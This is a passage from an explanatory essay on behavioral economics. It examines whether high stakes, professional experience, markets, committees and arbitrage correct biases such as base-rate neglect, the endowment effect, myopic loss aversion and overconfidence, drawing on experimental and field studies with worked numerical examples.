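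Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball question can also reveal a mistake. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat must cost 110 and the two together 120, which is too much. A student who answers 75 percent to the mammography problem can't check her answer this way unless she already knows how to combine the numbers. She can reread the question for another minute without getting any closer to the right answer.

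The times recorded in Nairobi fit this explanation. Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. That figure may understate the benefit of thinking longer, since students who are struggling also take more time. The selection task gives clearer evidence. Across all levels of payment, putting the problem in a familiar setting raised the share of correct answers from 14 percent with the cards to 57 percent with the drinking-age rule. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred had no detectable effect on either version.

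If know-how matters this much, higher stakes might help professionals more than students. Awasthi and Pratt's experiment gives some support for this. Among participants who did well on a test of perceptual ability, payment cut the share making errors from 44 to 21 percent, while the others did not improve. But Enke and colleagues looked for a similar difference by grades and intelligence-test scores and found no reliable one. Whether higher stakes help a professional probably depends more on knowledge of the particular problem than on general ability. For example, an accountant who can do the calculation but usually guesses could do better by trying harder.

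### What real stakes can buy

The students in Nairobi had at most 100 minutes and had to solve the problems alone. A company with $100 million at stake can take a month, hire a statistician, buy software or train its staff. Camerer and Hogarth accept that this limits what laboratory results can establish. Experiments hold know-how fixed, so they may understate the effect of incentives on people who have time to take classes, seek advice or practice.

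Some evidence supports this objection. Camerer and Hogarth cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies by Jenkins and colleagues, who found that simple laboratory experiments understated the effects of pay compared with field studies and more realistic simulations. However, 41 of the studies measured how much people produced, usually in clerical work. Only six measured quality, and pay had weak effects on it.

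Better evidence comes from experiments that teach people the method they lack. Camerer and colleagues taught some participants in a bargaining game to work backward from the final round, and those participants then bargained differently from the rest. The lesson was short, and a firm could easily have paid for it. Higher stakes can improve judgment in this way if they lead people to learn a method they would not have worked out during the task.

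People first have to realize that they need a second opinion. Enke and colleagues asked students how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 7. Their average confidence was 6.2 for the selection tasks, even though most answers to the card version were wrong. The large bonus hardly changed students' confidence. Someone that sure of an answer has little reason to pay for advice, whatever the stakes. An organization can avoid this problem by requiring a second opinion on every large decision, because then nobody has to notice the error to get one.

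The adviser also has to know the right method. A patient who pays for a second opinion on a positive mammogram may get the same wrong probability from another doctor, because doctors have often answered such questions incorrectly.

Incentives may reduce accuracy by leading people to override a good formula. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a formula for predicting which students had won honors, and told them that it was right 70 percent of the time and would be hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66 percent right. Those paid 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. Ashton found the same pattern in predictions of bond ratings. The difference in accuracy is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that findings of harm from incentives need replication. But they also cite a review of nearly a hundred field studies in which simple formulas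 predicted better than experts in areas such as medicine and graduate admissions, and the experts who ignore such formulas are often making high-stakes decisions.

High stakes also don't always give people more time to decide. An investor can postpone a purchase, but an officer judging a missile warning may have only minutes.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what help the decision-maker used. If an insurer sets its prices with a model that includes base rates, its actuaries' unaided answers to the mammography problem are poor evidence about those prices. But when the insurer's chief executive judges a merger after reading a short briefing, the size of the deal alone is no reason to expect fewer errors than in the laboratory.

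## Checking whether experience and feedback remove the bias

A chief executive may wait years to learn whether a merger paid off, whereas a weather forecaster usually learns by the next day whether a forecast was right. Over the same number of years at work, the forecaster therefore gets far more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### When experience builds skill

Psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics. He found evidence of real expertise among groups such as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence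 analysts performed poorly.

The best-known account of what separates these groups comes from two researchers who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions:

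- **Regular cues.** Something the person can observe must be reliably related to what happens next.
- **A chance to learn them.** The person needs long practice, with feedback that is both quick and clear.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues found that some nurses could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about specific cases revealed the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders can't learn such cues from public information, because a stock's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

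Weather forecasters and professional bridge players are well calibrated in their own fields, as Mellers and colleagues note. A bridge bid commits a player's side to winning a certain number of tricks, and she finds out a few minutes later whether it was too many. She can't know who holds which cards, so even a good bid sometimes fails. But over thousands of hands she can learn how often each kind of bid succeeds.

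Quick feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a remarkable record of predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Every new case made him more confident in his intuition.

People can also ignore accurate feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein concluded that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

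Most professionals meet the two conditions in only part of their work. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell, but this does not mean she can tell whether its stock is underpriced. Lists of professions with good and poor judgment are therefore only a rough guide. Intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, yet the Canadian analysts Mandel and Barnes studied made very accurate forecasts.

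Researchers also judge good performance in two ways. Klein's tradition usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues, whereas Kahneman's compares them with the best available formula. A psychologist can predict better than a novice but worse than a formula. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat professionals in 63, tied with them in 65 and lost in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to tasks where the cues are weak, because people struggle to detect such cues and use them inconsistently.

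### Trading experience and the endowment effect

The strongest evidence that experience can remove a bias concerns the endowment effect. In a 2003 study at a sports card show, John List gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half of the participants should have swapped, because about half would have received the one they liked less. About 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, compared with about 23 percent of ordinary collectors. Collectors who made at least six trades a month showed no significant endowment effect either.

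This comparison can't establish that trading removed the bias, because people who mind giving things up may trade rarely or leave the hobby. The most active traders would then show little endowment effect even if nobody had learned anything. In 2011, List addressed this problem by randomly assigning some people to get more trading experience than others. The added experience made them more willing to trade, so self-selection can't account for the whole difference.

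List's second experiment still did not show what people had learned. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguished uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether the other party is offering a bad deal. They suspected that the second kind kept people from swapping. They put participants through a series of practice exchanges in which they had to give up what they held, and the endowment effect disappeared in a later test.

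If Engelmann and Hollard are right, market experience teaches people that an ordinary swap is safe, without necessarily making them less averse to losses in general. Someone who trades sports cards comfortably might still refuse to sell a house for less than he paid. Even in the card market, experience did not remove every bias. In another of List's experiments, people who saw only one of two bundles offered more for ten good cards than for the same ten plus three worn ones. Professional dealers did this too, though to a lesser extent.

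### Traders who check prices often

*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were more prone than students to myopic loss aversion, which means avoiding a good investment because one checks it often and minds each small loss. List had expected experience to protect the traders from this bias too.

In each round, participants received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. Each unit bet had a one-in-three chance of gaining 2.5 units and a two-in-three chance of being lost, so the average profit was about 0.17 units per unit bet. Some participants bet on one round at a time and saw each result. Others set the same bet for three rounds at once and saw only the combined result.

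Suppose a trader minds losses 1.4 times as much as she values equal gains. The value to her of betting one unit is:

- One round: (1/3 × 2.5) − 1.4 × (2/3 × 1) ≈ −0.10
- Three rounds together: (1/27 × 7.5) + (6/27 × 4) + (12/27 × 0.5) − 1.4 × (8/27 × 3) ≈ +0.14

The bettor would turn down each bet on its own but accept all three as a package, because she would see only the combined result, in which wins offset many of the losses. Grouping the identical bets changes her decision, as in a framing effect.

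The traders responded to the grouping more strongly than students did:

| Average bet, out of 100 | One round at a time | Three rounds at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 students | 51 | 62.5 | 11.5 |
| 54 traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Haigh and List paid the traders four times as much per unit as the students to allow for the traders' higher earnings. The trader group included clerks and other exchange staff, though most of them had years of experience on the trading floor. Traders and students differed mainly in the three-round version, since the difference in the one-round version was not statistically significant. When participants bet money they had already won, the traders again responded more strongly to the grouping, but the evidence for this difference was weaker. It is safest to conclude that the traders clearly showed the bias and that their experience had not made it smaller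 than the students'.

Professional traders also behaved this way when they did not know they were in an experiment. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, invited currency traders to try a new trading platform. Some, chosen at random, saw the price of a fund updated every second, and the rest saw it updated every four hours. Both groups could trade at any time, so only the information differed. Toward the end of the two-week experiment, traders with frequent updates held 27 percent of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 36 percent for the others. Years of experience made no reliable difference to the effect.

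The traders with infrequent updates also made 53 percent more profit, but this is weak evidence about ordinary markets. Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise, so anyone who held more of it was likely to earn more, and one exceptional week raised its average return to 236 percent. The effect on holdings is better evidence, although it is based on the 151 professionals who traded, out of 342 people who registered.

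Other researchers have questioned whether myopic loss aversion appears outside artificial experiments. In response, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger tested more than 2,000 university students and still found the effect when they used realistic investment returns (*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, 2025). Retail traders' laboratory behavior helped predict their real trading but did not fully capture it (Iqbal, Islam and colleagues, *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions*, 2021).

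Price updates give a trader quick, clear feedback about a fund's value, but they don't show what frequent checking costs her. To learn that, she would have to compare her profits with those she would have made by checking less often, and trading screens don't display those hypothetical profits.

### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Finance chiefs receive direct evidence of their overconfidence. For more than a decade, researchers asked them to forecast the US stock market's return over the next year and to give a range they were 80 percent sure would contain it. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) analyzed more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that the ranges contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time.

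*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs over time. Their forecast ranges were far too narrow, although their forecasts were not too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 7.5 percentage points, but they needed another 23.1 points to become well calibrated, so they made only about a quarter of the necessary change. The trade magazine Benefits Canada quotes the finding that even the forecasters with the longest track records did not become well calibrated.

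Boutros and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the executives' strong initial convictions. Someone who is sure that returns vary little will treat a miss as bad luck and adjust only slightly. Executives also see few independent outcomes, because each forecast covers a whole year.

The finance chiefs' central forecasts were inaccurate because nobody can reliably predict the stock market, but that does not explain why their ranges were too narrow. An executive who could not predict the market could still have looked up how much annual returns had varied in the past and given a range wide enough to cover most of them.

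Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who were overconfident about the stock market were similarly overconfident about their own companies. Their market forecasts may therefore be relevant to their decisions at work, even though predicting the market is not their main job. The companies of overconfident executives also tended to invest and borrow more. This correlation doesn't show that overconfidence caused the investment, because companies that plan to expand may hire bolder executives.

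### Buying, selling and keeping score

Fund managers can be skilled at one decision and poor at a similar-looking one. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues examined institutional portfolios averaging $573 million. They compared each sale with selling another stock chosen at random from the same portfolio, and they judged purchases in a similar way. The managers' purchases did better than the random choices, but their sales did worse.

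Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Managers research purchases carefully, but often sell to raise money for the next purchase and choose stocks whose prices have recently risen or fallen a lot. They made better selling decisions on days when companies announced their earnings, which gave them a reason to look closely at what they held. Feedback may also play a part. Managers see how the stocks they buy perform because those stocks stay in the portfolio, but they would have to keep following a stock after selling it to discover that they should have kept it.

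Selling decisions also show the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Researchers have found it among individual and institutional investors in several countries, so professional status does not remove it. It can also be expensive. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, cite an estimate that the winners retail investors sold outperformed the losers they kept by 3.4 percent over the next year.

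Experience seems to weaken the disposition effect without reliably removing it. In 2005, Feng and Seasholes reported that Chinese investors who were both sophisticated and experienced no longer avoided selling at a loss, but were still too ready to sell at a gain. Seru, Shumway and Stoffman found in *Learning by Trading* (2010) that some investors improved with experience, while others discovered that they were bad at trading and stopped. Much of the apparent learning came from these investors leaving. Comparing veterans with beginners therefore overstates how much a typical beginner can expect to improve.

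The disposition effect can also distort what investors learn about themselves. Suppose a woman buys ten stocks. Five rise by 20 percent and five fall by 20 percent, and she sells four of the winners and one of the losers. If she judges her skill by her sales, she counts four successes and one failure, although her choices were no better than chance.

Gödker and colleagues found signs of this in the records of 1,479 clients of a Dutch financial institution. They asked the investors what percentage of the institution's other clients had earned a higher return in 2019, and compared the answers with actual trades and returns. Among investors with equal performance, self-ratings were 0.36 percentile points higher for each additional sale at a gain, after subtracting the number of sales at a loss. The association was stronger for the gains and losses that investors remembered, and they remembered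 their sales as better than they were.

The link is small, since even ten extra gains would correspond to fewer than four percentile points. The investors placed themselves at the 56th percentile on average and were actually at the 55th, so the group as a whole was not noticeably overconfident. Only 4.4 percent of the clients who received the survey completed it, so the results may not represent the rest. The link could also arise because investors who like to think well of themselves both avoid realizing losses and rate themselves highly.

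Gödker and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a computer decided what to sell. The 301 participants chose stocks, some of which were more likely to rise than others. For one group, the computer sold stocks that had gained value, and for the other, it sold stocks that had lost value. Both groups picked about the same number of good stocks (5.80 and 5.76) and earned similar profits, and everyone could see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held. Yet the participants whose winners were sold became more confident that they would beat most other people if they played again. In a second experiment, participants whose winners were sold also later took more risk.

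An investor with a long history of profitable sales may have learned to trust a skill he does not have. His whole portfolio, including investments he still holds at a loss, is better evidence of his ability.

### When the important event almost never happens

Experience is least informative about rare disasters. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant believe that the risk of a major explosion is 1 percent a year, while an inspector believes it is 3 percent. The plant has run for 50 years without an explosion. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is:

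- With a yearly risk of 1 percent: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61
- With a yearly risk of 3 percent: 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The record favors the operators' figure by 0.61 to 0.22, or about 2.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give the operators a 74 percent chance of being right. That is modest support from half a century of experience, which is longer than anyone works at a plant. A 30-year career without an explosion favors the operators' figure by only 1.8 to 1. It would take about 147 years without an explosion to favor it by 20 to 1.

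A single explosion would be three times as likely under the inspector's figure as under the operators'. One in the 51st year would cancel the evidence from the previous 50 years and leave the two figures almost equally plausible.

The operators' daily work does little to keep them from misjudging this risk. They may be excellent at keeping the temperature steady, because they see the effect of each adjustment within minutes. But a shortcut that raises the yearly risk from 1 to 3 percent will usually have no visible consequence during their careers, and each safe year may make the shortcut seem more acceptable.

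Records from many plants can supply evidence that no individual could gather. Fifty similar plants accumulate 147 plant-years in about three years. Pooling their records works only if the plants have similar risks and an explosion at one does not make an explosion at another more likely. Pooling is harder for risks such as nuclear war, because there is only one world to observe. A general who has served for 30 years without a nuclear war has seen the same outcome as everyone else, and his experience alone is weak evidence that the yearly risk is 1 percent rather than 3 percent.

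## Checking whether markets and committees reduce individual errors

People may keep making an error despite high stakes and long experience, but they rarely set a price or a national policy alone. Markets and committees combine many judgments, and the result can be more or less biased than the typical member's judgment. The result depends a lot on how strongly each person acts. A trader who buys a thousand shares moves the price more than one who buys ten, and a committee member who argues for twenty minutes usually has more influence than one who stays quiet.

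Suppose ten people answer a question, three of them correctly, and each then bets on his or her own answer. The share of the money on the right answer is:

- Everyone bets the same amount: 3/10 = 30 percent
- Those who are right bet 60 each and those who are wrong bet 30: 180/(180 + 210) ≈ 46 percent
- Those who are right bet 30 each and those who are wrong bet 60: 90/(90 + 420) ≈ 18 percent

Nobody changes their answer in any of these cases. Even in the best case, most of the money is still on wrong answers, and the three would have to bet more than 7/3 times as much as the others to change that.

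In most laboratory studies, every participant has to answer and every answer counts once, as if everyone had placed an equal bet. The studies' results can therefore overstate or understate the bias in a market price or a group's decision.

### Who bets, bids and votes

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, measured this kind of self-selection for 15 well-known errors, using 2,153 online participants. Most participants answered a question that tests for one of the errors and then joined an anonymous group of ten in one of three settings:

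- **Betting market.** Each person bet up to 100 points on his or her own answer. Those who were right divided all the money bet, in proportion to their bets.
- **Auction.** Each person bid for a chance at a 100-point bonus. The five highest bidders paid their bids, but only those whose own answers were right received the bonus.
- **Committee.** Each person cast up to 100 votes for his or her own answer, and everyone earned more when a larger share of the votes went to the right answer. The number of votes represents how hard a member argues.

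Only 28 percent of the answers were right. In all three settings, people with right answers acted more strongly on average. In the betting market, they bet an average of 65 points, while people with wrong answers bet 47. Bets of those sizes would raise the right answer's share of the money in the example above from 30 to 37 percent, which is a modest correction.

The correction varied greatly from one error to another:

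| Error | What people get wrong | In markets and committees |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | They underestimate compound interest | Shrank greatly |
| Limited iterated reasoning | They don't think enough steps ahead | Shrank greatly |
| Base-rate neglect | They give too little weight to how common something is | Barely changed |
| Correlation neglect | They treat reports that share a source as independent | Barely changed |
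| Winner's curse | They ignore what a seller's acceptance reveals | Grew |

A simple example shows why people can misjudge the winner's curse and still bet heavily on their answers. Suppose a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value. A buyer who offers $60 may reason that the company is worth $75 to her on average. But the owner will accept only if it is worth less than $60 to him. Companies sold at that price are worth an average of $30 to him and $45 to her, so she loses an average of $15 on each purchase. Any other positive offer also loses money on average, so her best offer is zero. When participants faced a problem of this type, those who got it wrong tended to bet slightly more on their answers than those who got it right.

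Enke, Graeber and Oprea had predicted that the size of the correction would depend on the confidence–performance correlation, which measures how closely people's confidence matches whether they are right. It would be 1 if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 if confidence gave no indication of who was right. They asked participants to estimate the chance that their answers were correct, and the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. It was lowest for a question about regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and highest for one about the gambler's fallacy.

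Errors shrank more when people's confidence was more strongly correlated with their performance. Across the 15 errors, the strength of that correlation correlated at 0.76 with the size of the correction, even though the people who stated their confidence were not the ones who bet, bid or voted. In additional groups where the same people did both, the figure was 0.93. Mostly the same errors shrank in all three settings, so the pattern seems to come from the errors themselves rather than from something particular to betting or voting.

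People may be better at noticing that a calculation is hard than that an intuition is wrong. Someone working out 20 years of compound interest may know that she is guessing, while an answer that neglects the base rate can feel obvious. Enke, Graeber and Oprea looked for this difference by checking how many people gave the same answer, because they expected a strong but wrong intuition to lead many people to the same mistake. In the correlation-neglect task, about half of all responses were identical, and confidence barely predicted who was right. In the compound-interest task, answers were more spread out and confidence was more informative. But this analysis covers only nine tasks, and questions like the bat-and-ball problem don't fit the pattern well, because many people give the same wrong answer to them, yet markets and committees did reduce the error.

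### Why average overconfidence is the wrong statistic

Participants were overconfident on all 15 tasks, and those who answered incorrectly were still 64 percent sure on average. A group's result depends on whether the people who are right are more confident than the people who are wrong, which average overconfidence does not measure. These findings therefore do not show that markets and committees would make every error worse.

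If all ten bettors in the example became more confident and bet 30 points more, those who are right would bet 90 each and those who are wrong would bet 60. The right answer would then attract 270/(270 + 420) ≈ 39 percent of the money, down from 46 percent but still more than the 30 percent that equal bets would produce. In an auction, adding 30 points to every bid would not change who wins.

A market can also fail to correct a group's errors when the group is not overconfident on average. Suppose three of ten people are right, and all ten say they have a 30 percent chance of being right. Their average confidence matches their record, but they have no reason to bet different amounts, so the market will be as wrong as they are. In the experiment, errors shrank slightly less when people were more overconfident on average, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

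The surveys of security officials and finance chiefs show that these groups are overconfident on average, but not whether their better-informed members are more confident than the rest, which would also affect a committee's decision. Researchers could find out by asking participants how sure they are and checking whether those who were right were more confident.

Measuring how much a market reduces errors is better than relying on an expert's guess. Enke, Graeber and Oprea asked 38 specialists, most of them in behavioral or experimental economics, to predict how much the auction would reduce seven of the errors. The specialists predicted reasonably well which errors would shrink most, but they generally expected the reductions to be larger and more similar across errors than they were. People who assume that markets will correct individual errors may be making the same mistake.

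These markets and committees were very simple. Participants made one decision with a slider, could not discuss their answers, and had no chance to learn from earlier prices. Enke, Graeber and Oprea also chose errors that many people make, so the average correction may not apply to other judgments. Errors can still hurt the people who make them even if the market price improves. For example, someone who avoids buying insurance because she finds it confusing will not distort its price, but she will be uninsured.

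### Base-rate neglect in experimental markets

Repeated trading gives people more opportunities to correct a price. In *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?* (1987), Camerer put problems like the mammography question into a laboratory market to test whether trading would correct prices. He explained in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?* (1990) that many economists expected market discipline to keep the error out of prices.

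Ganguly, Kagel and Moser later ran a similar experiment, which *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes in detail. Participants traded shares that paid 500 francs if an imaginary company succeeded and 50 if it failed. They knew how often such companies succeeded and heard a prediction from an analyst who was right 80 percent of the time.

Suppose 15 percent of companies succeed and the analyst predicts success. Out of 100 companies, the analyst will correctly predict success for 12 of the 15 that succeed, and wrongly predict it for 17 of the 85 that fail. The chance of success is therefore 12/29, or about 41 percent, and a share is worth (12/29 × 500) + (17/29 × 50) ≈ 236 francs. A trader who ignores the base rate will assume an 80 percent chance and value the share at 410 francs. The same method gives the values in the other cases:

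| Companies that succeed | Analyst predicts | Correct value | Value if traders ignore the base rate | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Success | 236 | 410 | Much closer to the biased value |
| 15% | Failure | 69 | 140 | Much closer to the biased value |
| 85% | Failure | 314 | 140 | Much closer to the correct value |
| 85% | Success | 481 | 410 | In between |

Most traders neglected the base rate in every version of the experiment, even after 16 rounds of trading. The price was much closer to the correct value when that value was higher than the biased one, because the rules gave more influence to traders who valued the shares more highly. Each trader had enough money to buy every share on the market, so a few traders who understood the problem could keep buying until the price rose. When the correct value was lower, they could sell only the two shares they started with. They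 could have pushed the price down further by short selling, which means borrowing shares in order to sell them, but the experiment did not allow it.

A similar experiment suggests roughly how many traders have to be right for market prices to be accurate. Kluger and Wyatt used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, but 70 to 80 percent of people usually stay with their first choice. Kluger and Wyatt let people trade one asset that included the right to switch and one that did not, so the first should have cost twice as much. Fehr and Tyran report that prices were usually close to the correct values if at least two of the six traders in a group understood the problem, but only a quarter of the groups had two such traders.

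A minority of clear-headed traders may also explain why a market on the 1988 US presidential election succeeded. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, found that it predicted the result much better than opinion polls did, although its traders showed substantial biases on average. They argue that prices depend on marginal traders, who are ready to buy or sell when the price moves a little, and that enough of these traders were unbiased. We can't tell from a single election how often a market will have enough of them.

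Camerer (1992), in *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets*, reviewed market experiments and concluded that markets often reduce individual errors without eliminating them. Prices departed from the correct values in the direction psychologists would predict. The endowment effect and traders' optimism about their own ability also led people to trade too little or too much. Because these markets were unusually competitive, Camerer expected errors to matter in two-party negotiations as well, where no third person can make a better offer.

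### When it pays to copy a mistake

People who see an error don't always have a reason to act against it. Fehr and Tyran distinguish strategic complementarity, where one person's action gives others a reason to do the same, from strategic substitutability, where it gives them a reason to do the opposite. A company whose rivals charge too much can often profit by raising its own prices, which spreads the error. But if its rivals produce too much, it usually does better by producing less, which offsets the error.

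In an experiment Fehr and Tyran published in 2001, players in groups of four acted as companies that did best by raising their prices when the others raised theirs. Halfway through, the researchers cut the amount of money in the game by two-thirds. Average prices should then have fallen from 18 to 6, leaving profits worth as much as before. Prices fell fairly quickly in groups that were shown what their profits could buy, but took much longer to fall in groups that were shown profits only as sums of money. Until prices adjusted, players earned roughly half what they should have.

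Few of the players seem to have misunderstood the figures. When Fehr and Tyran replaced three of the four players with computers that always chose the best response, and told the remaining player so, prices fell quickly even when profits were shown as sums of money. In the human groups, many players apparently kept their prices high because they expected others to be confused, so a small individual error had a large effect on the group.

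The confusion can also last. In a later game with two stable outcomes, one of them better for everyone, groups that were shown profits as sums of money drifted toward the worse one. Several players tried to lead their group to the better outcome by setting very low prices, but this was costly and they eventually gave up.

Fehr and Tyran got very different results when players did best by moving in the opposite direction from the others. They calculated how long prices would take to adjust if three of the four players expected the last average price to continue and the fourth anticipated this. Adjustment would take 11 rounds if it paid to copy the others, and 2 rounds if it paid to do the opposite. When players in the experiment earned more by doing the opposite, prices adjusted almost at once, and about 70 percent of players chose the new correct price immediately. These incentives also made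 errors more expensive, which may have led more players to think the problem through.

Asset markets can reward traders for trading against an error or for going along with it. The shares in the base-rate experiment lasted only one round, so a trader who knew their value could profit by trading against the error. If an asset lasts longer, she may do better by buying it when it is overpriced and selling it before the price falls. Smith, Suchanek and Williams found large price bubbles in experiments on an asset that paid dividends over 15 rounds, even though everyone knew its expected value. At times the price exceeded the most that the remaining dividends could pay.

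Fehr and Tyran report that professional stock traders produced these bubbles as readily as students. The bubbles disappeared when the same group played the same game three times, but investors rarely get to repeat a boom under identical conditions. In another experiment, Ackert and colleagues let each trader sell up to five borrowed units of the asset, which made bubbles smaller and less common. Borrowing was free there, but betting against a real asset can be expensive and risky.

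### Committees that discuss the decision

The committee members in Enke, Graeber and Oprea's experiment voted without talking. Discussion could correct more errors than voting because someone who sees an error can explain it to the others. But it could also do little if the others share the error and find each other's reasons convincing.

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) on biases that may lead governments toward conflict. These included reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), the intentionality bias (seeing harmful acts as more deliberate than they were) and taking risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals were. Neither hierarchical groups nor groups of equals significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as like-minded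 ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

These results are good evidence against assuming that discussion will remove a bias, though they do not prove that it never helps. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making" (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). Someone who argues that a president's advisers will correct his biases should therefore explain how they would do it.

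Voting can enlarge a bias that most members share. When Sheffer and colleagues gave legislators the disease problem, 41 percent chose the gamble when the options described gains and 80 percent when they described losses. If committees of five such legislators, drawn at random, decided by majority vote without discussion, the chance that at least three would choose the gamble would be 33 percent with the gains wording and 94 percent with the losses wording. The framing effect would grow from 39 percentage points to 61. The groups that Kertzer and colleagues studied were about as biased as individuals, so this calculation may exaggerate what happens when people deliberate.

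A committee is unlikely to notice a framing effect if all its members read the same briefing. Its staff could give half the members a program's success rate and the other half its failure rate. Members who compared briefings would then discover that they had read the same fact in two forms.

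## Checking whether arbitrage corrects prices

Someone who spots a mistake in a committee's briefing usually earns nothing by pointing it out, but an investor who spots a mistake in a market price can profit by trading against it. Many economists therefore expect prices to be about right even when most investors are wrong.

Milton Friedman (1953) and Eugene Fama (1965) argued that informed traders correct mispriced shares and profit at the expense of the traders who misprice them. Suppose a share is worth $50 and enthusiasts have bid it up to $60. An informed trader can borrow a share, sell it for $60 and buy it back for $50 later. Others will do the same until the price falls to $50. The enthusiasts lose money each time, so they eventually have too little left to affect prices. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) sets out this argument before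 challenging it.

Most investors can be wrong in this story, but the few who are right need several things:

- a close substitute for the mispriced asset, so that they can buy one and sell the other without betting on a whole industry
- the ability to sell short when a price is too high
- enough capital to move the price and to survive losses along the way
- enough time to wait until the price corrects

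In *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* (1985), Russell and Thaler ask when a market with some mistaken investors would behave like one with none. Thaler lists similar conditions in *The End of Behavioral Finance* (1999) and adds that the mistaken investors must neither control too much of the money nor sell short. If they wrongly think that X is worth more than Y, they will keep selling Y short even after informed traders have made the two prices equal. Thaler calls the conditions "tough to meet".

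Most markets outside finance don't meet the conditions for arbitrage, because nobody can sell the product short. Thaler describes a study of gyms where members could pay $70 a month or buy ten visits for $100. Those who paid monthly went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit, rather than $10. A rival gym would gain little by explaining the error to them, since it could charge them the same way.

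### Why informed traders hold back

Few shares have close substitutes. A trader who thinks technology shares are too expensive compared with oil shares can sell technology shares and buy oil shares. But Lamont and Thaler (2003) point out in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that peace in the Middle East could then make the oil price fall and lose her money even if she was right. She may also have misjudged what the shares are worth.

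Royal Dutch and Shell shares were much closer to perfect substitutes. The two companies agreed in 1907 to merge their interests on a 60/40 basis, so their shares should have traded in that ratio. Thaler reports that they deviated from it by more than 35 percent, a gap that taxes and trading costs could not explain.

De Long and colleagues explain how such a gap can last. In their model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever, so no news can make one worth more than the other. One always costs $1, but the price of the other depends partly on the mood of "noise traders", who act on worthless information. An informed trader who buys when noise traders are gloomy may have to sell when they are even gloomier. This risk makes her buy less, so the price stays wrong.

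The mistaken traders need not go broke either. If they are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset than informed traders do, and its price is low because everyone fears the next change in the mistaken traders' mood. They can then earn higher average returns than informed traders. The model shows that errors can survive competition, but not how often they do. It applies only to errors that many investors share across the market. If mistakes about different shares are unrelated, informed traders can correct these mistakes by spreading their money over many small bets.

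A trader can run out of capital even when a profit is certain. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine identical contracts on German bonds trading at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000, she must immediately pay another 5,000 marks. The prices will eventually meet, but if she cannot pay, she has to close her position at a loss.

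Most professional traders also manage other people's money, and those people may see only the loss. Shleifer and Vishny describe their reaction with a simple rule:

funds after the loss = funds before × (a × R + 1 − a)
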